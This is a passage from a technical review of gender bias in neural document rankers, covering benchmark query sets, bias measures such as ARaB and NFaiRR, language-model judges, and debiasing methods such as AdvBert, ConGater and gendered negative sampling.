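The experiments here that debias an encoder and then measure a classifier's fairness used BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT or older models. Recent work has mostly not extended them to newer encoders. In 2025, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured gender information in Jina Embeddings, a newer model popular for document search. As in BERT and RoBERTa, this information was easiest to extract from the last layer, which supplies the embedding. But they tested debiasing only on BERT and RoBERTa. Also in 2025, Hossain and colleagues used BERT and its relatives, and checked that debiasing preserved performance on later tasks but not whether it made the results fairer.

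The older results may not apply fully to current practice. Steed and colleagues and Tokpo and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders, so the encoders could relearn gender associations. Developers now often leave the embedding model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, so a correction to the embeddings stays in place. The closest evidence for this setup is Belrose and colleagues' LEACE experiment, in which the retrained classifier's gap was only about a fifth smaller than the original, a much smaller reduction than one might expect from removing all linear gender information.

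A test of current language models points the same way, although these models answer prompts and are not encoders. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, and separately to score applicants whose files differed only in the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for upper-class surnames than for common ones, yet scored the two groups of applicants practically the same. Across the eight models, the strength of the association correlated at only 0.20 with the difference in scores. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible.

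## Measuring gender bias in search results

No list of search results has a correct share of women and men, whereas an occupation classifier can be checked against the correct label for each biography. Researchers therefore first have to decide which searches should give balanced results and what counts as balance. Most of their work concerns the people the retrieved documents describe. How much exposure a ranking of résumés gives job candidates is a separate question.

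### When gender is part of relevance

A search for "earliest pregnancy symptoms" should return documents mostly about women, as in the earlier example of "ovarian cancer". A search for "how to become ceo" should not favor documents about one gender. If every result describes men, readers may conclude that the job is for men.

In *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) call queries like the one about CEOs fairness-sensitive because they mention no gender and people would judge gender-skewed results socially harmful. A fair system should respond to them with documents that represent the genders equally or don't mention gender.

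Some queries are harder to classify. One of the datasets below includes "healthy body fat percentage" as a gender-neutral query, but the healthy range differs between women and men. A good answer has to mention both, so gender is relevant even though balance is still a sensible goal.

### The query sets

Most studies use MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, ran a large set of these queries through seven rankers. For each ranker they took the 500 queries with the most male-leaning results and the 500 with the most female-leaning, which gave 3,924 different queries. Three crowdworkers then classified each query, and Rekabsaz and Schedl dropped those on which all three disagreed. This left 3,750 queries: 1,202 male, 742 female (such as "earliest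 pregnancy symptoms"), 41 for other or multiple genders, and 1,765 non-gendered (such as "what is the meaning of resurrect").

The set contains only queries with unusually skewed results, so it probably overstates the bias of an ordinary search. Six of the seven rankers used to select the queries were neural, so a query with skewed results only in neural rankers had more chances of being included than one with skewed results only in a keyword search.

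Rekabsaz and colleagues narrowed the 1,765 queries to 215, a set known as MS MARCO Fair. Two postdoctoral researchers checked whether each query was non-gendered and whether biased results would be socially problematic. They counted a query as problematic if it related to an area where gender equality is still a challenge, such as careers, health, politics or domestic duties. The set includes only queries on which both agreed. For example, it includes "when do babies start eating whole foods" because results that mention only mothers would reinforce the idea that women should look after children. The same procedure produced 30 queries from a smaller benchmark, the TREC 2019 Deep Learning Track.

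Both sets rely on whatever passages the collection contains. Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) instead wrote 118 queries and supplied the documents for *Grep-BiasIR*. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has male, female and neutral versions, making 708 documents. For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant document's male version is titled "What enables some men to become CEOs?", and the other versions replace "men" with "women" or "people". If a ranker consistently scores the male version above the female one, the difference must come from the gendered words. This makes the dataset useful for studying a model's internals, as Chen and colleagues did.

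A higher ranking for the neutral version is harder to interpret. An article about what enables people to become CEOs arguably answers the query better than one about only men or only women, so a ranker could rank it higher because it is more relevant.

### Rank bias and average rank bias

Rekabsaz and Schedl measure bias with lists of 32 male and 32 female words, such as "he" and "woman". Each document d gets a male magnitude m(d) and a female magnitude f(d). In the Boolean version, a magnitude is 1 if the document contains any word from the corresponding list and 0 otherwise. In the term-frequency version, it is the sum of the logarithms of those words' counts. As written, this formula ignores words that occur only once, because log 1 = 0, but that is probably unintended.

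Rank bias (RaB) is the average difference over the top t documents for a query q:

RaB_t(q) = (1/t) Σᵢ [m(dᵢ) − f(dᵢ)], with i running from 1 to t.

Average rank bias (ARaB) computes RaB at every cutoff up to t and averages the results, which gives the highest-ranked documents more weight:

ARaB_t(q) = (1/t) Σₓ RaB_x(q), with x running from 1 to t.

A ranker's overall score is the average over all queries. Positive values mean a lean towards men and negative values a lean towards women.

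### Neutrality and NFaiRR

Rekabsaz and colleagues replaced this signed difference with neutrality, a score for how far a document avoids or balances mentions of the groups. They also extended the lists to 158 words per gender, including first names. If m and f are now the numbers of male and female words in a document, its neutrality is

ω(d) = 1 if m + f ≤ τ, and otherwise ω(d) = 1 − |m/(m + f) − ½| − |f/(m + f) − ½|.

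A document with six female and four male words scores 0.8, and one that mentions only men scores 0. The threshold τ is 1 in the experiments, so a lone gendered word in a document doesn't affect its score.

The fairness of a ranking adds up these scores with a discount for lower positions, as NDCG does for relevance:

FaiRR = Σᵢ ω(dᵢ)/log₂(1 + i).

NFaiRR is a ranking's FaiRR divided by the highest FaiRR that any reordering of the candidate documents could achieve. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fairest.

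Suppose a query has three candidate documents, ranked in an order that gives neutrality scores of 1, 0 and 1. The discounts are 1, 0.631 and 0.5, so FaiRR is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order puts the two neutral documents first and gives 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NFaiRR is 1.5/1.631 = 0.92. If the candidates had included a third neutral document, the ideal would have been 2.131 and the same ranking would have scored 0.70.

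If the second document mentions only men and the others contain no gendered words, the Boolean version of RaB is 0, 0.5 and 0.33 at the three cutoffs, so ARaB is 0.28. If that document mentioned only women instead, ARaB would be −0.28 but NFaiRR would still be 0.92. A ranker that produced the first ranking for one query and the second for another would have an average ARaB of 0, the ideal value, even though neither ranking is neutral.

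### Two opposite findings about neural rankers

Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, with six neural rankers on the 1,765 queries. All seven returned results that leaned towards men. Over the top ten results, the term-frequency ARaB was 0.076 for BM25, and 0.102 and 0.100 for cross-encoders built on BERT base and BERT large. The Boolean scores, in the same order, were 0.031, 0.057 and 0.054. The neural rankers scored lower than BM25 in only 4 of 96 comparisons across different measures and cutoffs. Rekabsaz and Schedl conclude that neural rankers intensify gender bias.

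A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. On the 215 fairness-sensitive queries, BM25 had an NFaiRR of 0.786, while two BERT rankers scored 0.852 and 0.854. The researchers attribute this to noisier results from BM25. The second study also used different queries, a different measure, longer word lists and much smaller versions of BERT, with two and four layers, any of which could explain why the findings differ.

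Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*, make it possible to separate some of these causes, because they tested eleven rankers on both query sets. They also propose a measure called TExFAIR. It calculates each gender's share of the gendered words in the whole ranking, giving more weight to words in short documents and in high positions. The score is

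TExFAIR = 1 − R × (|p_male − ½| + |p_female − ½|),

where p is a gender's share and R is the rank-weighted proportion of documents with at least one gendered word. Higher is fairer.

| Ranker | NFaiRR, 1,765 queries | TExFAIR, 1,765 queries | NFaiRR, 215 queries | TExFAIR, 215 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.723 | 0.748 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Five bi-encoders | 0.788–0.799 | 0.761–0.773 | 0.894–0.915 | 0.896–0.906 |
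| Three cross-encoders | 0.770–0.780 | 0.752–0.765 | 0.885–0.890 | 0.881–0.895 |

BM25 has the lowest score in every column, so the change of queries does not explain the contradiction. On the same 1,765 queries, BM25 looks less biased than BERT by ARaB but less neutral by NFaiRR. Model size does not explain it either, since BM25 also scored lower than models much larger than the two from 2021.

ARaB depends on which queries are used. *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* (SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) measured five rankers built on compact language models before trying to debias them. The rankers' term-frequency ARaB was between 0.065 and 0.086 on the 1,765 queries but between −0.031 and 0.030 on the 215. The lean towards men largely disappears on the 215 queries, where it would matter most, so it is too strong to claim that neural rankers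 favour men in general.

The choice of model may also affect how much neural rankers intensify bias. Three of the five compact rankers scored below the 0.076 that Rekabsaz and Schedl reported for BM25 on the 1,765 queries, although all five scored above BM25 in the Boolean version. The comparison is approximate because the two studies may have used different word lists.

### Skews that cancel out

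The main explanation is probably that opposite skews cancel in ARaB. Suppose a keyword search returns four passages about men in its top ten for one query and four about women for another, and the rest contain no gendered words. A neural ranker returns one passage about men and nine neutral ones for each query. Boolean RaB averages 0 for the keyword search and 0.1 for the neural ranker, so the neural ranker looks more biased even though 90% of its passages are neutral, compared with 60% for the keyword search.

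In TExFAIR, as in ARaB, a passage about women can offset one about men within a ranking, but a male-leaning query cannot offset a female-leaning one. BM25 still had the lowest TExFAIR scores, which suggests that the cancellation is mostly between queries.

Human labels support this. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, had crowdworkers label the top ten passages from BM25 and three cross-encoders as male, female or neutral, for 20 queries from each set. They report a combined score, CWEx, at several weightings:

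CWEx = α × (neutral exposure) − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|,

where exposure is a group's share of the results after discounting lower positions. Solving for the two parts shows that neutral passages had 48% of the exposure in BM25's results for the non-gendered queries, compared with 59% to 60% for the cross-encoders. For a typical query, BM25's male and female exposure differed by 29 percentage points. Yet the overall difference that Mousavian and colleagues report is only 3.5 points, presumably because they averaged over the queries before comparing the genders. The overall difference was no larger for the cross-encoders, so this sample does not show neural rankers intensifying bias, but 20 queries are too few to settle the matter.

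### Relevance and the collection

An experiment by Rekabsaz and colleagues may help explain why neural rankers return more neutral passages. In each ranking, they moved to the top the passages that human assessors had judged relevant. On the 215 queries, this raised the NFaiRR of BM25 by 0.023 and that of the BERT rankers by 0.006. The relevant passages were apparently more neutral than the ones BM25 had ranked highly, which fits the explanation that BM25's results were noisy.

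On the 30 TREC queries, the order was reversed: BM25 scored 0.984 and the BERT rankers 0.967 and 0.974. Moving the relevant passages to the top lowered every ranker's score to about 0.965. The relevant passages were less neutral than BM25's results, and in both sets the more accurate BERT rankers were closer to the neutrality of the relevant passages. Rekabsaz and colleagues draw no general conclusion about relevance and fairness, but a ranker's NFaiRR may depend as much on its accuracy and the collection as on its treatment of gender.

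Abolghasemi and colleagues tested more directly how the models treat gender. They swapped the gendered words and names throughout the collection, repeated the searches and scored how similar the rankings were before and after, where 1 means identical. On the 215 queries, BM25 scored 0.973 and the cross-encoders scored between 0.951 and 0.960. On the 1,765 queries, BM25 scored 0.976 and the cross-encoders between 0.971 and 0.975. BM25 was the least sensitive to gender on both sets, although it returned the least neutral results.

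BM25 only matches words, so if a query contains no gendered words, swapping the gendered words in the documents should barely change their ranking. It can still return passages that are mostly about men if those are the ones that contain the query words. The small effect of a swap also doesn't show that the neural rankers are unbiased. Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that a model may associate words such as "nurse" with women, and swapping pronouns leaves those words in place.

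### Word lists

All the automatic measures so far depend on word lists and can give misleading scores for even simple passages. Mousavian and colleagues give the example of a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who had trouble managing "her sons's hair". The passage has two male and two female words, so its neutrality is 1, although the patient is a boy. "A nurse should wash her hands" also scores 1, because its one gendered word is within the threshold.

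Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, 2022) examined how much such choices matter for BM25's results on the 1,765 queries. When they randomly removed words from the lists, the range of scores narrowed, so the measures became worse at telling biased queries from unbiased ones. They also ranked the queries by each measure and split them into four equal groups. NFaiRR and ARaB agreed fairly well on the most and least biased queries, but the two measures shared only about half of the queries in each middle group.

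A debiasing method could therefore appear to work by one measure and fail by another, as Klasnja and colleagues warn. Reporting several measures partly addresses this problem. *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, a recent paper on training fairer rankers, uses both query sets and reports ARaB, NFaiRR and a third measure based on a psychological word-counting tool. But all three measures count words, so they may miss the same biases.

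*Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* (Ratz, Schedl and colleagues, 2024) compares the results for a non-gendered query with those for male and female versions of it, without analysing the documents. If the results for "how to become ceo" are more like those for "how can a man become ceo" than those for the same question about a woman, the ranker is treating the male version as the default. Ratz and colleagues found this method less sensitive to wording than measures based on gendered words. But the comparison is relative, so if all three queries return the same ten articles about men, the non-gendered results are equally close to both gendered versions and the measure shows no skew.

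### Two genders and the goal of neutrality

The datasets and measures also treat gender as binary. The neutrality formula can include more than two groups, but each group needs a list of words that clearly indicate it. Krieg and colleagues note that English has few such words for other genders. A passage about a non-binary person who uses "they" would count as neutral. Judgements about which queries are sensitive also depend on who makes them. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge that the person who wrote their queries and both reviewers were women with a Western background.

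Perfect neutrality is a questionable goal even with two genders. Abolghasemi and colleagues consider the query "who is the best football player". A ranking that alternates between articles about female and male players represents both genders, but its NFaiRR is 0 because each article mentions only one. A ranking with only male players also gets 0. TExFAIR can distinguish the two rankings, and its correlation with NFaiRR across queries is only 0.34 to 0.55.

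Neutral wording can also make people less visible. To create a neutral list of important scientists, Krieg and colleagues shortened "Sara Josephine Baker", "Ben Barres" and "Lauren Esposito" to their surnames. Readers can no longer tell from the list that two of the three are women. The original is better for someone who wants search results to challenge the idea that scientists are men.

NFaiRR also doesn't measure whether the results are useful. Putting BM25's top 200 passages in random order would give an expected NFaiRR of 0.948 on the 215 queries, higher than the score of any ordinary ranker that Rekabsaz and colleagues tested. They treat the random order as a baseline that shows how much rankers could improve, and propose a debiased ranker, AdvBert. But a random order would be useless to anyone searching, so a fairness score means little without a relevance measure such as NDCG.

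### Language models as judges

Mousavian and colleagues propose replacing the word lists with a language model that labels each passage male, female or neutral. They tested GPT-4o and four smaller models with up to four prompts each, which differed in the number of examples and in whether they included a request for reasoning. They compared the models' labels with those in Grep-BiasIR and with the crowdworkers' labels for 893 MS MARCO passages.

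The table shows agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Grep-BiasIR | MS MARCO passages |
|---|---|---|
| Word-list neutrality | 0.270 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o, asked for reasoning | 0.858 | 0.456 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one example | 0.713 | 0.572 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no examples | 0.613 | 0.218 |

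The best judge on each dataset agreed with people much more than the word list did. Mousavian and colleagues describe the improvements as 58.77% and 18.51%, but these are differences between kappa values multiplied by 100, not increases in the share of passages labelled correctly.

The results for ordinary passages are much less reliable than the headline figures suggest. On the MS MARCO passages, 12 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt agreed with people less than the word list did. Adding one example to the prompt raised Llama's kappa from 0.218 to 0.572, but GPT-4o did worse with three examples than with none. Mousavian and colleagues compared the prompts on the same labels they used for the final scores, so the best values are probably somewhat too high. Newer models may be less sensitive to the prompt.

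The best judge's advantage over the word list also looks modest when measured by accuracy. The word list correctly separated neutral from gendered MS MARCO passages 78.4% of the time, while the judge chose the correct one of three labels 81.5% of the time. The judge's task was harder, but 71% of the passages were neutral, so labelling every passage neutral would have been 71% accurate.

The human labels are part of the problem. The three crowdworkers who labelled each passage agreed only moderately, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.575. They were also told to look for explicit references to gender and to treat words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" as neutral. A model that agrees closely with their labels can therefore work out whom a passage is about, as in the example of the boy and his mother, but may still miss a passage that stereotypes women without mentioning them.

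The judges may also be biased. On Grep-BiasIR documents about topics stereotypically linked to women, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for topics linked to men. Mixtral, another of the models, had a larger gap in the other direction, at 63.3% for topics linked to women and 75.9% for topics linked to men. A judge that misses more of the documents about one gender could make a balanced ranking look skewed or hide a real skew.

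## Reducing bias in trained ranking models

Even a random order can score well on neutrality, so a higher NFaiRR means little unless the results stay relevant. Besides NDCG, most researchers in this area measure relevance by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each query scores 1 divided by the position of its first relevant passage, or 0.25 if that passage comes fourth, and MRR is the average of these scores. Most train rankers on MS MARCO and test them on the 215 fairness-sensitive queries, the 1,765 non-gendered ones, or both.

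### AdvBert

Rekabsaz and colleagues built AdvBert by adding gradient reversal to their two-layer and four-layer BERT cross-encoders. A cross-encoder has no separate document embedding, so the adversary works on the CLS vector for the query and passage together. One layer turns this vector into a relevance score, s, while a small network tries to predict from it whether the text is gendered or neutral. For a query q with a relevant passage d⁺ and an irrelevant one d⁻, the loss is

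L = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻)) + A(q, d⁺) + A(q, d⁻).

The first part is zero once the relevant passage scores higher by at least the margin m. A is the adversary's classification loss, and λ again sets the strength of the gradient reversal.

The adversary's labels come from the same word-list neutrality score that NFaiRR uses, so it predicts whether a passage mentions one gender more than the other, but not which one. About 79% of the training examples were neutral, and this imbalance kept the adversary from learning to recognise the gendered ones, so reversing its gradient removed no gender information. Rekabsaz and colleagues fixed this by sampling equal numbers of neutral and gendered examples. They started with a ranker that was already trained, trained the adversary alone, and then trained both together.

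Saving 20 versions of the model during each run, with several values of λ, gave 80 versions of the four-layer ranker. Choosing by NFaiRR, the fairness measure, alone raised that score from 0.854 to 0.931 but lowered NDCG, the relevance measure, from 0.252 to 0.197. A rule that weighed both measures selected a milder version with an NFaiRR of 0.900 and an NDCG of 0.258, so relevance did not suffer. For the query "how important is a governor?", AdvBert moved a passage that calls the governor "he" from second place to eighth.

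In a pilot test, Rekabsaz and colleagues also deleted gendered words from the queries and passages, but this did not make the rankings fairer. Like BM25, a ranker whose input omits the word "he" can still put a passage about a man first. AdvBert's adversary may do better because it can also detect other signs that a passage is gendered, such as the style of a biography.

### A neutrality penalty for bi-encoders

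In *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization*, Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2022) replaced the adversary with a direct penalty. They trained the query encoder of a bi-encoder to score a large set of candidate documents together. The document embeddings stay the same, so a company would not have to re-encode its collection.

Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, write the loss as

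L = KL(P_y ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_s ‖ P_ω).

Each P is a list of shares that add up to 1. The softmax function computes it from the relevance labels y, the ranker's scores s or the documents' neutrality scores ω. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the ranker's scores give three passages shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first passage mentions only men and the others are neutral, their neutrality scores are 0, 1 and 1. These scores become shares of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the penalty is 1.02. If all three passages are neutral, each gets a share of one third, and the penalty is still 0.46.

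That remaining penalty is unrelated to gender. It arises because the ranker clearly prefers one passage, while equal neutrality scores correspond to equal shares. As written, the loss therefore also discourages the ranker from separating relevant from irrelevant passages, which may explain part of the drop in ranking quality.

Zerveas and colleagues report much stronger bias reduction than adversarial training achieves, and better relevance for the same reduction. When Masoudian and colleagues applied the penalty to DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, raising λ from 0 to 20 increased NFaiRR from 0.904 to 0.972 but cut MRR from 0.234 to 0.079.

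### ConGater and adjustable debiasing

A company that trains with a penalty has to choose λ in advance and train a new model for every setting. Masoudian and colleagues designed ConGater to avoid this. It adds a gate after each transformer layer, which multiplies every coordinate of the layer's output by

g = 1 − log₂(c + 1)/(1 + eᵛ).

A small network computes v from the layer's output, and the user chooses the strength c, between 0 and 1. At c = 0, every g is 1, so the gate has no effect. A coordinate with v = −2 keeps 48% of its value at c = 0.5 and 12% at c = 1.

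For search, Masoudian and colleagues first trained the ranker for relevance with the gates off. They then froze it and trained the gates at full strength, using both the relevance loss and the neutrality penalty. Training never used intermediate strengths, but raising c still increased neutrality gradually. At full strength, ConGater reached an NFaiRR of 0.970 with an MRR of 0.168, about twice the MRR of the fully retrained model at nearly the same neutrality. Ordinary adapters with the same penalty reached a similar NFaiRR of 0.965, but their MRR was only 0.023. Some of ConGater's advantage may come from learning relevance first, since the other models learned relevance and neutrality together.

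Masoudian and colleagues also tested ConGater on classification, using gradient reversal instead of the neutrality penalty. The table shows results for BERT. The probe columns give accuracy averaged across the attribute's groups, so random guessing would score 50% for gender and dialect.

| Method | Occupation | Gender probe | Hate speech | Dialect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 84.6% | 67.3% | 81.0% | 92.9% |
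| Gradient reversal, all weights | 84.0% | 60.8% | 81.0% | 84.4% |
| Gradient reversal, adapters | 84.2% | 61.9% | 79.8% | 75.6% |
| ConGater, full strength | 85.0% | 58.7% | 81.0% | 67.5% |

ConGater removed the most information about both attributes without lowering accuracy on either task. But the gap in true positive rates between groups shrank only slightly.

If only the query encoder has gates, as the training method of Zerveas and colleagues suggests, a search engine could change c for each query without storing a second set of document embeddings.

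### Gendered passages as negative examples

A ranker learns from irrelevant passages as well as relevant ones, and engineers usually pick the irrelevant ones at random from BM25's results. In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) instead used 20 irrelevant passages for each query, of which 12 were the most gendered in BM25's top 1,000 and eight were random. Their method requires no change to the model or the loss.

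With BERT-base, NFaiRR on the 215 queries rose from 0.878 to 0.955, while MRR went from 0.223 to 0.227. When more than 60% of the irrelevant passages were gendered, MRR on ordinary queries fell significantly. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that the ranker then learns to avoid gendered passages instead of learning relevance.

### Penalties in the ranking loss

SeyedSalehi and colleagues build the same idea into the loss by adding a bias score, B, to each irrelevant passage:

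L = max(0, m − s(q, d⁺) + s(q, d⁻) + B(d⁻)).

If the margin m is 1 and the irrelevant passage has a bias score of 0.5, the relevant passage must outscore it by 1.5 instead of 1. The penalty applies only to irrelevant passages because MS MARCO averages just 1.06 relevant passages per query. If the single relevant passage for a query mentions gender, penalising it could stop the ranker from learning what relevance is.

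On the 215 queries, MRR fell from 0.203 to 0.188 for the four-layer BERT but rose from 0.173 to 0.190 for the two-layer version. The bias percentages that SeyedSalehi and colleagues report are hard to interpret because ARaB was close to zero from the start. For ELECTRA, another small model, a change from −0.009 to 0.005 counts as a 46% reduction, although the results went from leaning slightly towards women to leaning slightly towards men.

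Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri later tried penalising gendered relevant passages too, and rewarding neutral ones, in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*. Contrary to the earlier worry, penalising gendered relevant passages raised the four-layer BERT's MRR by 10.7% and its NFaiRR by 8.2% on the 215 queries. However, MRR rose from only 0.18 to about 0.20, and NFaiRR from 0.81 to about 0.88, which is close to the 0.205 and 0.874 that Bigdeli and colleagues measured for the same small BERT without debiasing. The penalty may therefore have partly made up for a weak starting point.

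Two other losses compare groups of documents rather than penalising individual ones. *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization* calculates how well documents about each gender do in pairwise comparisons within a training batch, then penalises the t-statistic of the difference between genders. On the 1,765 queries, this significantly reduced bias with little loss of relevance.

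*Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (2022) trains adapters in BERT using documents with male, female or neutral pronouns. The ranker tended to score the male versions higher for the same query. Training adds a penalty equal to the average of α(z − z′)², where z and z′ are the scores of two documents whose pronouns differ in gender, and α is a separate weight for each combination of genders.

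This penalty is meant to produce equal treatment rather than neutrality, so it does not demote every document that mentions gender. But because the pairs are random, one document may be relevant and the other not, and the penalty then penalizes a difference that should exist.

### Curricula based on bias or loss

A curriculum sets the order in which a model learns from its examples. *Bias-Aware Curriculum Sampling For Fair Ranking* introduces biased examples in stages, so that the ranker can first learn to judge relevance fairly. This requires a bias score for every example.

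*Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, from the 2026 WSDM conference on web search, uses the ranker's own loss instead. It multiplies each example's loss by

w = 1 − λₜℓ,

where ℓ is the loss rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the batch, and λₜ falls steadily to 0 during training. Early on, the ranker therefore learns mostly from easy examples. The reason for expecting this to help is that in MS MARCO, queries about men are more similar to their relevant passages than queries about women are, so the loss carries some information about gender.

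By the same argument, if examples about women have higher losses, the weights reduce their influence, which could leave the ranker worse at queries about women. The paper offers a proof that the gap in loss between the genders never grows. But the formula in the proof implies that ordinary training, where λₜ is 0, would leave the gap unchanged to a first approximation, which is hard to believe.

In the paper's tests on the 215 queries, the curriculum had a higher MRR than training with gendered negatives (0.208 vs. 0.182) and a term-frequency ARaB much closer to zero (0.008 vs. 0.094). The paper concludes that the curriculum reduces bias more. But gendered negatives did better on NFaiRR (0.909 vs. 0.880) and on a psychological word-counting measure.

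### The Backpack ranker

*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae et al., 2025) reduces the influence of gender when the ranker is already in use. A Backpack language model gives each word several fixed vectors, called senses, and represents a text as weighted sums of its words' senses. For each sense, Afzali and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she". A strongly negative similarity means the sense separates the genders. They then multiplied the two most gender-sensitive senses of every word by 0.5.

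On the 1,765 queries, term-frequency ARaB over the top ten results fell from 0.064 to 0.056, and MRR on ordinary MS MARCO queries fell from 0.334 to 0.325. BM25's ARaB was 0.063, so the ranker was about as biased as BM25 before the change. Because the change affects all words, it could also weaken the association between "nurse" and women, which a penalty on gendered passages does not target. The test can't confirm this, since ARaB here counts only three words for each gender. The method works only with Backpack models, so a company could not apply it to an existing BERT ranker.

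### Results side by side

The table gives results for the 215 queries. Results can be compared only within a test, because the tests use different models and training set-ups.

| Test | Method | NFaiRR | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Rekabsaz and colleagues, four-layer BERT | None | 0.854 | 0.216 |
| A | AdvBert, milder version | 0.900 | 0.215 |
| A | AdvBert, most neutral version | 0.931 | 0.160 |
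| B: Bigdeli and colleagues, four-layer BERT | None | 0.874 | 0.205 |
| B | AdvBert | 0.941 | 0.152 |
| B | Gendered negatives | 0.968 | 0.200 |
| C: Masoudian and colleagues, DistilBERT | None | 0.904 | 0.234 |
| C | Neutrality penalty, λ = 5 | 0.943 | 0.183 |
| C | Neutrality penalty, λ = 20 | 0.972 | 0.079 |
| C | ConGater, c = 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.208 |
| C | ConGater, c = 1 | 0.970 | 0.168 |
| D: *Self-Paced Fair Ranking*, small BERT | AdvBert | 0.875 | 0.175 |
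| D | Penalty on irrelevant passages | 0.821 | 0.182 |
| D | Gendered negatives | 0.909 | 0.182 |
| D | Neutrality penalty | 0.965 | 0.001 |
| D | Loss-based curriculum | 0.880 | 0.208 |

Gendered negatives did best in test B and ConGater in test C, but no test compares the two. Test B probably used one of the more aggressive versions of AdvBert, since AdvBert's MRR was low there.

The neutrality penalty's MRR in test D is suspicious. Masoudian and colleagues got an MRR of 0.079 with an even higher NFaiRR. The paper behind test D also reports a lower MRR over the top 20 results than over the top ten, which is impossible because the top 20 include the top ten. A failed training run or a misprint seems more likely than a real property of the method.

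Reducing bias may also harm relevance less than the drop in MRR indicates, because each query has only about one labelled passage, and a neutral passage that answers the question equally well usually counts as irrelevant.

### Removing stereotypes or demoting gendered text

NFaiRR rises whenever passages without gendered words replace passages that mention one gender, whether or not the replaced passages were stereotyped. An article on how women became surgeons lowers the score in the same way as one that assumes all surgeons are men. Several results suggest that the methods mostly demote gendered text in general.

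A ranker whose scores were unrelated to neutrality among a query's candidates would have an expected NFaiRR of 0.948, the same as a random order. AdvBert stayed below this level in every test, but gendered negatives reached 0.968 and ConGater 0.970. The rankers that scored above it must be favouring text without gendered words, unless the most relevant passages are also unusually neutral. The threshold is approximate because the candidates may differ between studies.

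AdvBert may also demote some passages that people would want. When the passages judged relevant were moved to the top of the rankings, NFaiRR rose slightly for the ordinary BERT rankers but fell by 0.014 for the four-layer AdvBert. The relevant passages were therefore less neutral than the ones AdvBert had ranked highest.

Training with gendered negatives reduced relevance more on some queries than on others. For Bigdeli and colleagues' three larger models, MRR changed by between −3.4% and +0.6% on ordinary MS MARCO queries. It fell by 6.5% to 7.6% on the 1,765 non-gendered queries that Rekabsaz and Schedl had selected for their unusually skewed results. Relevant passages for these queries probably mention gender more often, so a ranker that avoids gendered passages would lose more relevance.

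The balance between men and women also improved less than neutrality did. On the 215 queries, the shortfall from a perfect NFaiRR shrank by nearly two-thirds for all three models. Boolean ARaB fell by just over a quarter for two of them and was almost unchanged for BERT-base, at 0.016. BERT-base returned far fewer gendered passages, but the overall difference between male and female ones remained.

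This matters most for queries where gender is relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues chose gendered negatives for all training queries, presumably including those about pregnancy, where the most gendered passages are mostly about women. The ranker may therefore learn to rank passages lower even when they are relevant to such queries. MRR averaged over all queries could hide this, and their paper does not report results for gendered queries separately.

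### Training on the measure itself

AdvBert's labels, the neutrality penalty and ConGater's training for search all use the same neutrality score that NFaiRR averages. A ranker trained this way can improve its NFaiRR result by learning to recognise the words on the score's list of gendered words. A passage that uses "he" for every surgeon and "she" equally often for every nurse counts as perfectly neutral, so neither the training nor the test penalises it.

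There are signs that this inflates the gains. The loss-based curriculum and the Backpack ranker do not train on neutrality scores, and both made fairly modest improvements, though they may just be weaker methods. Selecting AdvBert's version by NFaiRR could have added to the problem, but Rekabsaz and colleagues limited that risk by choosing the version on some queries and testing it on others.

Some of the improvement carries over to other measures. SeyedSalehi and colleagues scored the four-layer AdvBert with a tool that has its own lists of male and female words, and its bias score fell from 0.654 to 0.426. So AdvBert had not just learned to avoid the words on one list. But this tool also counts words. A better test would have people, or a language model like the judges Mousavian and colleagues tried, label passages that were not scored during training.

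### Reordering without retraining

If a word list defines fairness, a search engine can apply the list directly to its results. Sorting the candidates by neutrality gives an NFaiRR of 1 by definition, but greatly reduces relevance. Uncertainty-based reordering, a method from 2023, treats each relevance score as a range instead of an exact number. It limits this loss by moving documents mainly where the ranker is unsure of their order.

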